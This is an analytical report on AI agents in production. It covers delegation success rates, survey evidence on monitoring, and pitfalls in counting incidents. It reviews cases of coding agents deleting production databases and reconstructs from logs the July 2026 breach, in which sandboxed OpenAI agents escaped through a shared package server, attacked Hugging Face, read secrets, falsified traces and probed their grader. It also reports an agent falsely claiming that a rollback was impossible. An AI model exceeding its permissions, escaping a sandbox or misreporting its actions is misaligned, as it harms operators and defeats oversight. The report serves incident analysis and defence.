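| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even with the same agents. If they grew more confident and delegated harder tasks, the rate would understate the agents' improvement. Better agents probably account for a large part of the increase, but these figures cannot show how large.

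An average of 46% is not much help to someone deciding whether to delegate a particular job. OpenAI also broke down the results for 1 August to 18 October by kind of work. The Russian site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the figures for technical questions and for building environments:

| Kind of work | Completed without human intervention |
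|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching the training of a model | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

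An operator can use such a breakdown to decide which work to delegate. Suppose a job takes an engineer three hours by hand, and the engineer must check whatever the agent produces. If the agent fails, the engineer does the job by hand after all. With a success rate of *p*, the engineer's average time per job is the time for the check plus (1 − *p*) × 3 hours:

| Success rate | With a 30-minute check | With a one-hour check |
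|---|---|---|
| 79% (monitoring training) | 1 h 08 min | 1 h 38 min |
| 46% (average for two-to-four-hour tasks) | 2 h 07 min | 2 h 37 min |
| 25% (writing serving code) | 2 h 45 min | 3 h 15 min |

Delegation saves time if *p* is greater than the time needed to check the work divided by the time needed to do it by hand. If checking takes one hour, *p* must be above 33%. An operator who knew only the average would delegate both kinds of work and lose time on the serving code.

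This calculation undervalues failed attempts by treating them as worthless, since an engineer can often finish a partial solution. It is also too optimistic in assuming that the check catches every failure. TechRadar notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

For infrastructure, the harm a mistake can do matters more than the time saved. Faulty serving code can take a service down, whereas a mistake by an agent that only monitors a system leaves the system unchanged. But even monitoring can't safely be left entirely to an agent with a 79% success rate. The figure doesn't show whether the other 21% were false alarms, which waste someone's time, or missed problems, which can ruin weeks of training.

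Benchmark results may not carry over to agents in use. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with extrapolations from METR's tests, which measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a given success rate. Naam estimated that, at 80% success, OpenAI's agents could handle tasks that take a person up to about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and Google's could handle tasks of up to about nine minutes. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

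Part of this gap comes from how the two kinds of data measure success and time. Test tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while colleagues' requests are often vague. METR also bases task lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster. The comparison gives operators good reason to measure success on their own tasks, but it does not show that the models are weak.

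OpenAI has also described agents that work on live infrastructure. When an alert shows that ChatGPT has become slower, an agent investigates and proposes a fix, which an engineer reviews. OpenAI counted more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months. The agents identified a cause in over 600 of them, or about 35%. The count is OpenAI's own, with no comparison with engineers working alone, and it doesn't show how many of the other 1,100 or so investigations had a cause to find.

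After a fix goes live, another agent in the system checks whether performance has returned to its baseline, a step other operators could copy. The share of fixes followed by a recovery would be a better measure than the number of causes the agents named. Some slowdowns would have ended without a fix, for instance when fewer people were using the service, so the operator would also need to know how often that happens.

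### What teams say about monitoring and debugging

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked teams why they limit their agents and how they look for faults, which company logs do not show. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot.

These systems had little autonomy. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some teams gave their agents only read access. For example, one agent that helps engineers run live services writes bug reports but cannot change anything in production. A person can read every step of such short runs, so these teams needed less of the tooling that long traces require.

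Human review was also the most common method of checking, used by 74% of those who answered the question, compared with 52% for AI judges and 42% for fixed rules. Many used more than one method. Every interviewed team that used an AI judge also had people review its decisions. Some teams sent experts the answers with low confidence scores, along with a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample can reveal errors that the judge scored with high confidence.

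Only 31 respondents answered that question, so even if they were a random sample, the true share relying on people could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues found participants through their professional networks, events and an online course. They also included only systems that had reached users, which would leave out teams that had abandoned their agents because nobody could find the faults. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Agents have become much more capable since 2025, so the limit of ten steps is probably out of date for many teams.

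The interviews are more informative about why checking is difficult. Coding teams can run tests within minutes, but the first sign that an insurance-approval agent has made a mistake may be a financial loss or a patient's delayed treatment. A low failure rate this week may then only mean that the failures have not surfaced yet. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers, so they relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions, and monitoring in production.

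For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software engineering agents at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. Teams sometimes treated a test as the standard for correct behaviour because it existed, even though nobody had established that it measured the right thing. Debugging was hard because a failure could come from the model, the scaffold, a tool or a combination of them, so there might be no single faulty line to repair.

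Both studies found that a new model version can change an agent's behaviour even when the team has changed nothing. Lyu and colleagues call this the "change nothing, change everything" effect. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break their agents. This agreement between separate sets of interviews is stronger evidence than either study's percentages, and it is a good reason to record the model's version with every run.

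Lyu and colleagues' survey adds less than the interviews because respondents rated statements drawn from those interviews, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. Agreement with the five main changes in how teams work ranged from 71% to 95%. The statements therefore sounded familiar to other developers, but the survey did not measure how often the problems occur.

Surveys by companies that sell monitoring or programming tools are weaker evidence still. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026) uses a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software. In it, 56% of respondents had difficulty testing systems that behave differently each time, and 36% struggled to set up reliable evaluation. The paper concludes that teams need tracing and evaluation inside their programming software, and it proposes a product of that kind.

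The conclusion may be right, and Pan and colleagues also found that most checking was manual. But JetBrains recruited respondents from its own research panel, which may attract people who already like programming tools. JetBrains also chose the questions, and it has little reason to publish a survey that finds no need for its products. Respondents can report that something is difficult without having measured it, so the 56% figure doesn't measure how many runs failed or how many teams had an incident.

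Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the agents they studied, so their reports share part of this weakness. The companies can choose which results to publish, and outsiders cannot recalculate those results. But their logs record what agents and users did, so they are better evidence than a survey of opinions.

### When a rising count hides a falling rate

Suppose a company records ten agent incidents in March and twenty in October. A headline could truthfully report that incidents had doubled. But the company's agents made 10,000 runs in March and 40,000 in October:

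| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Runs | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The rate per run has halved. The number of runs is called the *exposure*, because it measures how many opportunities there were for something to go wrong. An operator planning how many engineers should be on call needs the number of incidents, which has doubled, while someone asking whether the agents have become more reliable needs the rate. With so few incidents, though, the evidence for an improvement is not conclusive. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about 6% of the time.

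Use of AI agents has grown quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. A public list of agent incidents would therefore have grown over this period even if agents had behaved no worse.

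The number of runs may be a poor measure of exposure if runs become longer, because a longer run contains more actions that could go wrong. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents worked fewer total hours than people until June 2026. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. Johnston and colleagues also found that the share of individual users who requested at least one task longer than eight hours had risen almost tenfold since January. As runs lengthen, incidents per run could rise while incidents per action stayed the same. For deletions, the most useful rate is probably incidents per deletion.

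**Changing users.** A falling rate does not always mean that agents have become safer, because the users and their tasks may have changed. Codex grew fastest among people outside its original audience of software developers. In the invented company, suppose that most of the new runs came from office staff who use agents to write documents:

| | March: runs | March: incidents | October: runs | October: incidents | Rate per 1,000 runs, both months |
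|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure work | 6,000 | 9 | 8,000 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Office work | 4,000 | 1 | 32,000 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 20 | 1.0, then 0.5 |

The overall rate still halves, even though neither kind of work has become safer. An engineer who saw only the overall rate might conclude that a recent change to the agent's instructions had worked, and give the agent more access to production. The operator can avoid this by comparing rates within each kind of work, and within each group of users if their habits differ.

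**Unreported failures.** People may also become less likely to report incidents. New users are often unsure what counts as one, and someone who has approved an agent's actions automatically may not want to admit it. If staff reported half of all incidents in March but only a quarter in October, the true numbers of incidents would be 20 and 80, and the rate would be 2 per 1,000 runs in both months.

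The operator can estimate the number of unreported incidents by having someone examine a random sample of runs without a reported incident. If a review of 1,000 such runs in October found three incidents, the estimate for all 40,000 runs would be about 120, six times the reported number. Because the sample contained only three incidents, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 350, but even 25 would mean that the reports were incomplete. The reviewer also has to check the state of the systems the agent changed, because the trace of a run like the certificate renewal shows no error.

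A monitor counts only what it was built to detect, so changing the monitor can change the count even if the agents stay the same. Wang, Pei and colleagues point out that conventional software for finding unusual patterns in logs cannot detect some failures specific to agents, such as a plan based on something the model made up. A company that uses only such software could report no planning failures while having many, then see the count jump when it adds a check for them. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July 2026 breach, so its later counts are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

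The count can also fall because the monitor has become worse. According to an October OpenAI incident report mentioned by EconoTimes, two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An operator can guard against this by regularly planting a few known faults and checking that the monitor still reports them. The operator should also record the date of every change to the monitor. If the traces from March still exist, the operator can apply the new rules to them to get a count comparable with October's.

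## Incident reports of agents that damaged live systems

Counts show how often agents fail, but not how a particular failure happened. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are useful for understanding how failures happen, because someone directly involved in each has publicly described it.

| | PocketOS | Replit | Amazon | Personal website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | April 2026 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
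| What the agent did | Deleted a production database, apparently with its backups | Deleted a production database during a freeze on changes | Deleted and recreated an environment, according to unnamed sources | Emptied a production database |
| Permission | An access key from an unrelated file | Development access that also reached production | A misconfigured role, according to Amazon | Direct access from the developer |
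| Who could see it | The hosting company's API received the request, but nobody had to confirm it | The user, in a chat | Amazon's staff | The developer, in the agent's messages |
| Best public evidence of the cause | The request, which both sides published | The agent's messages and a statement by Replit's chief executive | Amazon's statement, which press reports partly dispute | The command, as the developer described it |
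| What changed | Deletions through the API can be undone for 48 hours | Replit separated development and production databases | A colleague must review production access | The developer rebuilt the site |

### PocketOS: one request to Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane, the founder, published an account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

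The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. It looked for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request, and the production database was gone within nine seconds. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

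Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms the request and the key but differs from Crane's on the data loss. Railway recovered all the data, so Crane's description of the loss was out of date within days. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the customer's own backups had only looked unavailable because the request had also hidden them.

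The second point is how much access the key gave. Crane wrote that every Railway key in effect had full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a key gave it more access than the work required. A narrower key might not have helped, though, because as Abdelwahab describes them, those keys limit which project or environment someone can reach, not what they can do there. A key for managing production domains could presumably still have deleted a production volume.

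Railway's dashboard already allowed users to undo a deletion for 48 hours. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extends this to the API and gives the incident as the reason. The gap had come up before in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, where a customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway did recover PocketOS's data, so deletion was not permanent in at least that case.

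### Replit: a wrong answer about recovery

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted a database that, according to Fortune (2025), held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development.

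The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there, or overwritten it while rebuilding. Operators should therefore check the recovery options in the system itself before acting on what an agent says about them.

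Besides separating the databases, Replit improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* adds that the agent got better at consulting the documentation before it answers, which directly addresses the false statement.

NDTV quotes Masad's promise of a postmortem, but Replit does not appear to have published one. The strongest evidence that the shared database was a cause is the rebuilt incident described earlier, in which current models destroyed production data only when the tests used the production database. The rebuild does not establish what happened in 2025, because Wang, Alam and colleagues made running the tests the harmful action, whereas Replit's agent named a different command.

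### Amazon: two accounts that could both be true

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes that caused an outage in December. The report's central claim, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, was that the agent chose to "delete and re-create the environment." According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the report relied on four unnamed people and put the interruption at 13 hours. Amazon had written an internal report on the cause but never published it.

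Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

An overly broad role explains why the December deletion was possible, but not why anyone attempted it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. Amazon also argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand. That is true, but an engineer with the same role might have been much less likely to delete a whole environment.

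Amazon told CRN that Kiro requests authorization by default. An engineer may have approved the deletion, or may have changed the setting so that the agent didn't need approval. Amazon should have three records that outsiders lack: the approval log, which would show whether an engineer approved the deletion; the cloud audit log, which would identify the account that sent the request; and the role's configuration on that day, which would show how much access the role gave.

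A company's explanation can also change while staff are still writing it. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document about a later series of outages first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported that this reference had been deleted before staff met to discuss the document. Amazon says that only one of the outages involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, but confirming that would require both drafts and the underlying logs.

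### A command that only seemed to compare

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about the July 2026 case. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal website's production database and allowed the model to run commands and repair the database's structure.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the production database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied production. This affected all 22 tables, and two of them vanished because the old files Prisma used to rebuild the database did not include them. Backups and other sources supplied most of the lost content.

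A filter for words like "delete" or "drop" would have missed this command. The evidence was in the command's arguments, which standard instrumentation records only if the operator opts in.

On the day Antipov's article appeared, Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of Prisma has no shadow database. Prisma is promoting its own product, but removing the shadow database would have prevented this accident.

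### What an agent's explanation is worth

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as the agent "on the record". But the agent wrote it after the event, in answer to a question, whereas a log entry is recorded during the event. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that when a model explains its answer, it runs a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever produced the answer, so the model may construct a plausible story instead.

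How someone asks an agent what happened probably affects its account too. Lemkin told Replit's agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, and Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin also had it write an apology to Replit's support team. An agent told to apologize is likely to do so whatever led to the deletion.

Convincing self-criticism is also not a good reason to trust a model's judgment. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify which answer a teenager had written, then explain their reasoning after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, but in separate blind sessions it was the least accurate model and the most confident. This is limited evidence about agents, because guessing an author's age is very different from operating a database, and the researchers measured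 self-criticism by counting words.

Some of what the two agents wrote is about events, which records can check. 80 Level quotes the Replit agent's account in detail.

| Agent's statement | What could check it |
|---|---|
| **PocketOS:** Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The user's messages |
| It did not read Railway's documentation first | A complete list of its tool calls |
| Its rules forbade destructive commands | The system prompt and project rules |
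| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Text it wrote before the request might mention the assumption, but could not prove that it drove the action |
| **Replit:** It ran `npm run db:push` without permission | The command log and the user's messages |
| Another tool had reported "No changes detected" | That tool's result in the trace |
| It "panicked" because the database looked empty | Query results could show whether the database looked empty, but no log could show panic |
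| A rollback was impossible | Lemkin's attempt, which showed that this was false |

The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted in its confession does not cover what the agent did. Crane says that the rule matches Cursor's documented instructions and the project's own, but it forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history. The agent deleted a storage volume, which is not a git command, and argued only that the deletion was worse than one. An operator who took the confession literally might repeat the rule in stronger words instead of extending it to cover cloud storage.

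Confessions are still useful as leads. The Replit agent named a command that an engineer could look up in seconds, and the PocketOS agent named an assumption about staging that Railway could check against the volume's settings. In the July case, the agent stopped and immediately and correctly told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

However, operators can't count on such a report. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* tested six small models on database tasks with hidden hazards. In at least a fifth of the trials where the agent did damage, it left no usable report, usually because it had reached its turn limit before writing one. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the damaging change. Larger models may well do better.

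A model that explains a run to an operator should work from the recorded steps. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), people rated explanations of 36 runs. Explanations from a model that was simply asked to explain the trace read well and seemed reasonably complete, but they were less faithful to the trace than those from a system that first organised it into structured steps.

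### Agent, permissions or service

The facts of the PocketOS case support three different explanations:

| Explanation | Supporting fact | Record that tests it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose badly | It deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete | Trace, user's messages and system prompt | A different model or better instructions |
| The permissions were too broad | A key meant for web domains could delete storage | The key's scope, and what Railway displayed when Crane created it | A key limited to domains |
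| The service was unsafe | A deletion took effect at once through the API, but users could undo one made in the dashboard | Railway's request log and documentation | A delay before permanent deletion |

All three are true, and changing any one of them could have prevented the deletion or made it easy to undo. Much of the argument is therefore about who should make the repair and who should pay. Crane had contacted lawyers and mainly blamed Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab emphasised that the agent's interpretation of its task had drifted, although Railway also changed its API. Amazon, which makes both Kiro and the cloud it runs on, blamed an access setting. Each account may be accurate, but each also suits the party giving it. None includes a full trace, whereas the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face left logs that let investigators reconstruct much more.

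Experiments can separate some of these causes. Wang, Alam and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim that agents cause the harm more often when a certain hazard is present:

effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

Researchers built 108 replications of reported incidents and ran five current models on them. Depending on the model, agents made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the setup contained the hazard, and in at most 1% when it didn't. This is a strong reason to repair the setup first. But agents avoided the mistake in at least two thirds of the runs with the hazard, so their choices matter as well.

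Both Crane and Lemkin had given their agents rules, and the experiments help explain why the rules did so little. When the researchers repeated a rule to the agent, most of the harm remained. When they added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, such as tests that would erase the production database, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. In many of these cases, the agent seems to have lacked a fact about the system it was working on. The replications can't show whether this was true at PocketOS or Replit, because the researchers did not have those companies' logs.

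In both of those cases, something the agent could not reach saved the data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* describes a third such case, in which an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database and its automatic snapshots in February 2026. The data was restored a day later from a copy that AWS support held internally.

### What case reports cannot show

A report may be wrong about whether an agent was responsible. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but Wang, Alam and colleagues found that the broadcaster's own investigation had attributed the loss of the finished season to human error. They checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source available for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after correcting details such as numbers,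 dates or model names. Two records conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

Even an accurate incident report can't show how often a permission leads to damage, because nobody counts the runs in which the same permission did no harm. For example, the company in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* did not classify the two harmless table deletions described earlier as security incidents, so no public list would include them.

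If a hosting company's customers accidentally deleted two volumes through its API in a month, the accident rate would be one in 100 if they made 200 deletions in total, but one in 100,000 if they made 200,000. Only the hosting company can count the deletion requests, and it could separate agents' requests from people's only if its logs identified the caller. Railway's API handled the PocketOS request just as it would have handled one from an ordinary script.

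The rates in Wang, Alam and colleagues' experiments do not fill this gap, because the researchers built every replication around a hazard that had already caused a reported incident and made sure the ordinary way of doing the task led to it. An agent in daily use may rarely encounter such a hazard.

Larger tallies of reported incidents also don't show how risky each kind of action is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorted 207 reported incidents and exploits involving files. Agents had overwritten or otherwise written to files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Agents probably write files far more often than they delete them, so these figures don't show that writing is riskier. People are also more likely to report the loss of a whole drive than damage to a file they can quickly restore.

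Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* claims 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security software, including a product for agents, so it benefits from a long and alarming list. Investigators can use the list to find cases, but before relying on one, they should trace it to an account by the victim or the company involved and check whether another entry describes the same event.

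*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that the available evidence does not establish a rate of production incidents, and that this does not settle how urgently an exposed production system needs protection. That is reasonable when the fix is easy to make. One case showed that a single request could delete a company's database, and Railway could decide on a 48-hour delay without knowing how often this happened. But an operator considering a more burdensome measure, such as having a person approve every change in production, needs to know how often agents make harmful changes there.

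## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, reconstructed from logs

OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers all used logs to reconstruct the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a flaw and must use that flaw to break in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, and left out the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents shared a server that supplied software packages, and some that could not solve their tasks began leaving each other messages on it. Agents reached the internet from that server and, between 11 and 13 July, got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

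*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

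### More than six weeks of signals

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the signals that reached people:

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep, a search for open connections on other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
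| 4–5 July | The package server failed under heavy use. After an alert, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline and replaced it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an unidentified AI agent system | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
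| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies compared records and made the link |

In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone emphasise the May observation, which came 46 days before the breach. But the responders on 27 June knew more. They had identified the evaluation, the message board and the agents' use of the server to reach other parts of the network, yet they still advised against stopping the run. These agents were supposed to be hacking, so a port sweep that would be alarming from an ordinary program may have looked normal for this kind of run.

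That is a guess, because OpenAI does not explain the advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap, because the fix depends on whether the responders had no rule to follow, had no authority to stop the run, or misjudged what the agents could do.

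On 5 July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had found it eight days earlier. They treated the incident as a fault in the server. Staff removed a shared password, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, these changes repaired a contextual factor, a tool open to attack, but left a system factor in place, because the research model had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access. About 19 hours after the first of the new runs began, agents were leaving messages on the rebuilt server by a different method.

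An alarm on the number of new entries per hour on the server, with normal package downloads as the baseline, would probably have gone off early and might have drawn attention to the board. The relevant part of the server held about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues identified 1.2 million of these as messages or pieces of shared files. Of the rest, less than 5% appeared to come from ordinary use.

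OpenAI's security tools monitored the infrastructure and produced the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. The main gap was in monitoring the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI had until then focused on its internal coding agents. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, nevertheless calls the incident a total lack of oversight and quotes a statement that models under evaluation ran on a system "not monitored by default".

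Delay also did harm on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI store.

The two companies connected their investigations through identifiers that both had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's responders found. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside storage account where the agents kept files. Before the companies made this connection, Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems but not whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI had not identified a victim of its agents' strange behavior.

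### What Hugging Face could see from outside

Hugging Face uses an AI model to sort its security alerts, and a correlation between several alerts exposed the breach. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Mowshowitz objects that Hugging Face had not applied in advance to the programmes that give trusted defenders wider access to commercial models. A company has to arrange either that access or a model it can run itself before an incident.

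A fuller account followed on 27 July, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Many of the details came from logs outside its own systems. The agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to another cloud company's customer and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them to its own.

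noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day:

| 9 July | 10 July | 11 July | 12 July | 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,779 | 1,135 | 7,677 | 3,892 | 1,130 |

About 44% of the recorded actions took place on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The counts include only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so a low count for a day may be partly due to missing logs.

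These records were better evidence of what happened than of why. Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages and chains of thought, found hundreds of agents whose main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Many already had a way to produce the right answer, but they wrote that an automated grader would also check how they had got it, and they wanted to find out how that grader worked.

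Either motive would lead an agent to search for the benchmark's files and download them, so the two are hard to distinguish using only a log of actions. OpenAI, which had the agents' reasoning, still describes the attack as a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues give more evidence for their version, although that evidence rests partly on AI-written summaries. The motive matters for the fix, because better protection of the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to look for information about the grader.

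Reconstructed timelines can also mislead the people who clean up afterwards. On SANS's *SEC536* course page, someone who co-wrote another post-mortem, which the incident's responders reviewed, warns that agents can unintentionally fabricate large amounts of evidence. The warning's advice is that rebuilding affected machines from clean copies is safer than trusting a reconstructed path that may be partly false.

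### How investigators tested the traces

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked with the 1.2 million entries, which formed more than 70,000 separate messages and files, and with about 1,300 traces. Most traces were very long, often many millions of tokens.

The first traces the investigators received were a poor sample. OpenAI had chosen about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them to an author in the sample. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

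For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 traces, covering every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. Some of the most important findings came only then, including that agents had successfully falsified parts of their traces. The investigators also learned that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was one agent's name. Anyone who collects traces by searching for known symptoms risks the same gaps.

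They then repeated the check with 100 new messages. In 93 cases they found the exact action that had written the message. In six they found the agent but not the action, often because the trace ended too early or a sandbox reset had wiped the records from that period. In one case they found neither. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the traces recorded a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the plausible ranges are about 95% to 100% for the first figure and 86% to 97% for the second.

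An operator can run a similar check with little effort by choosing random events from one log and looking for them in another. The check covers only what the first log contains, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever posting on this board would not have appeared in the sample. Agents did use other channels, although OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package server were on this board.

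The traces gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 15:00 at step 260, they would place step 230 at 14:30. But if step 205 was a job that took 50 minutes, step 230 would have happened at about 14:55.

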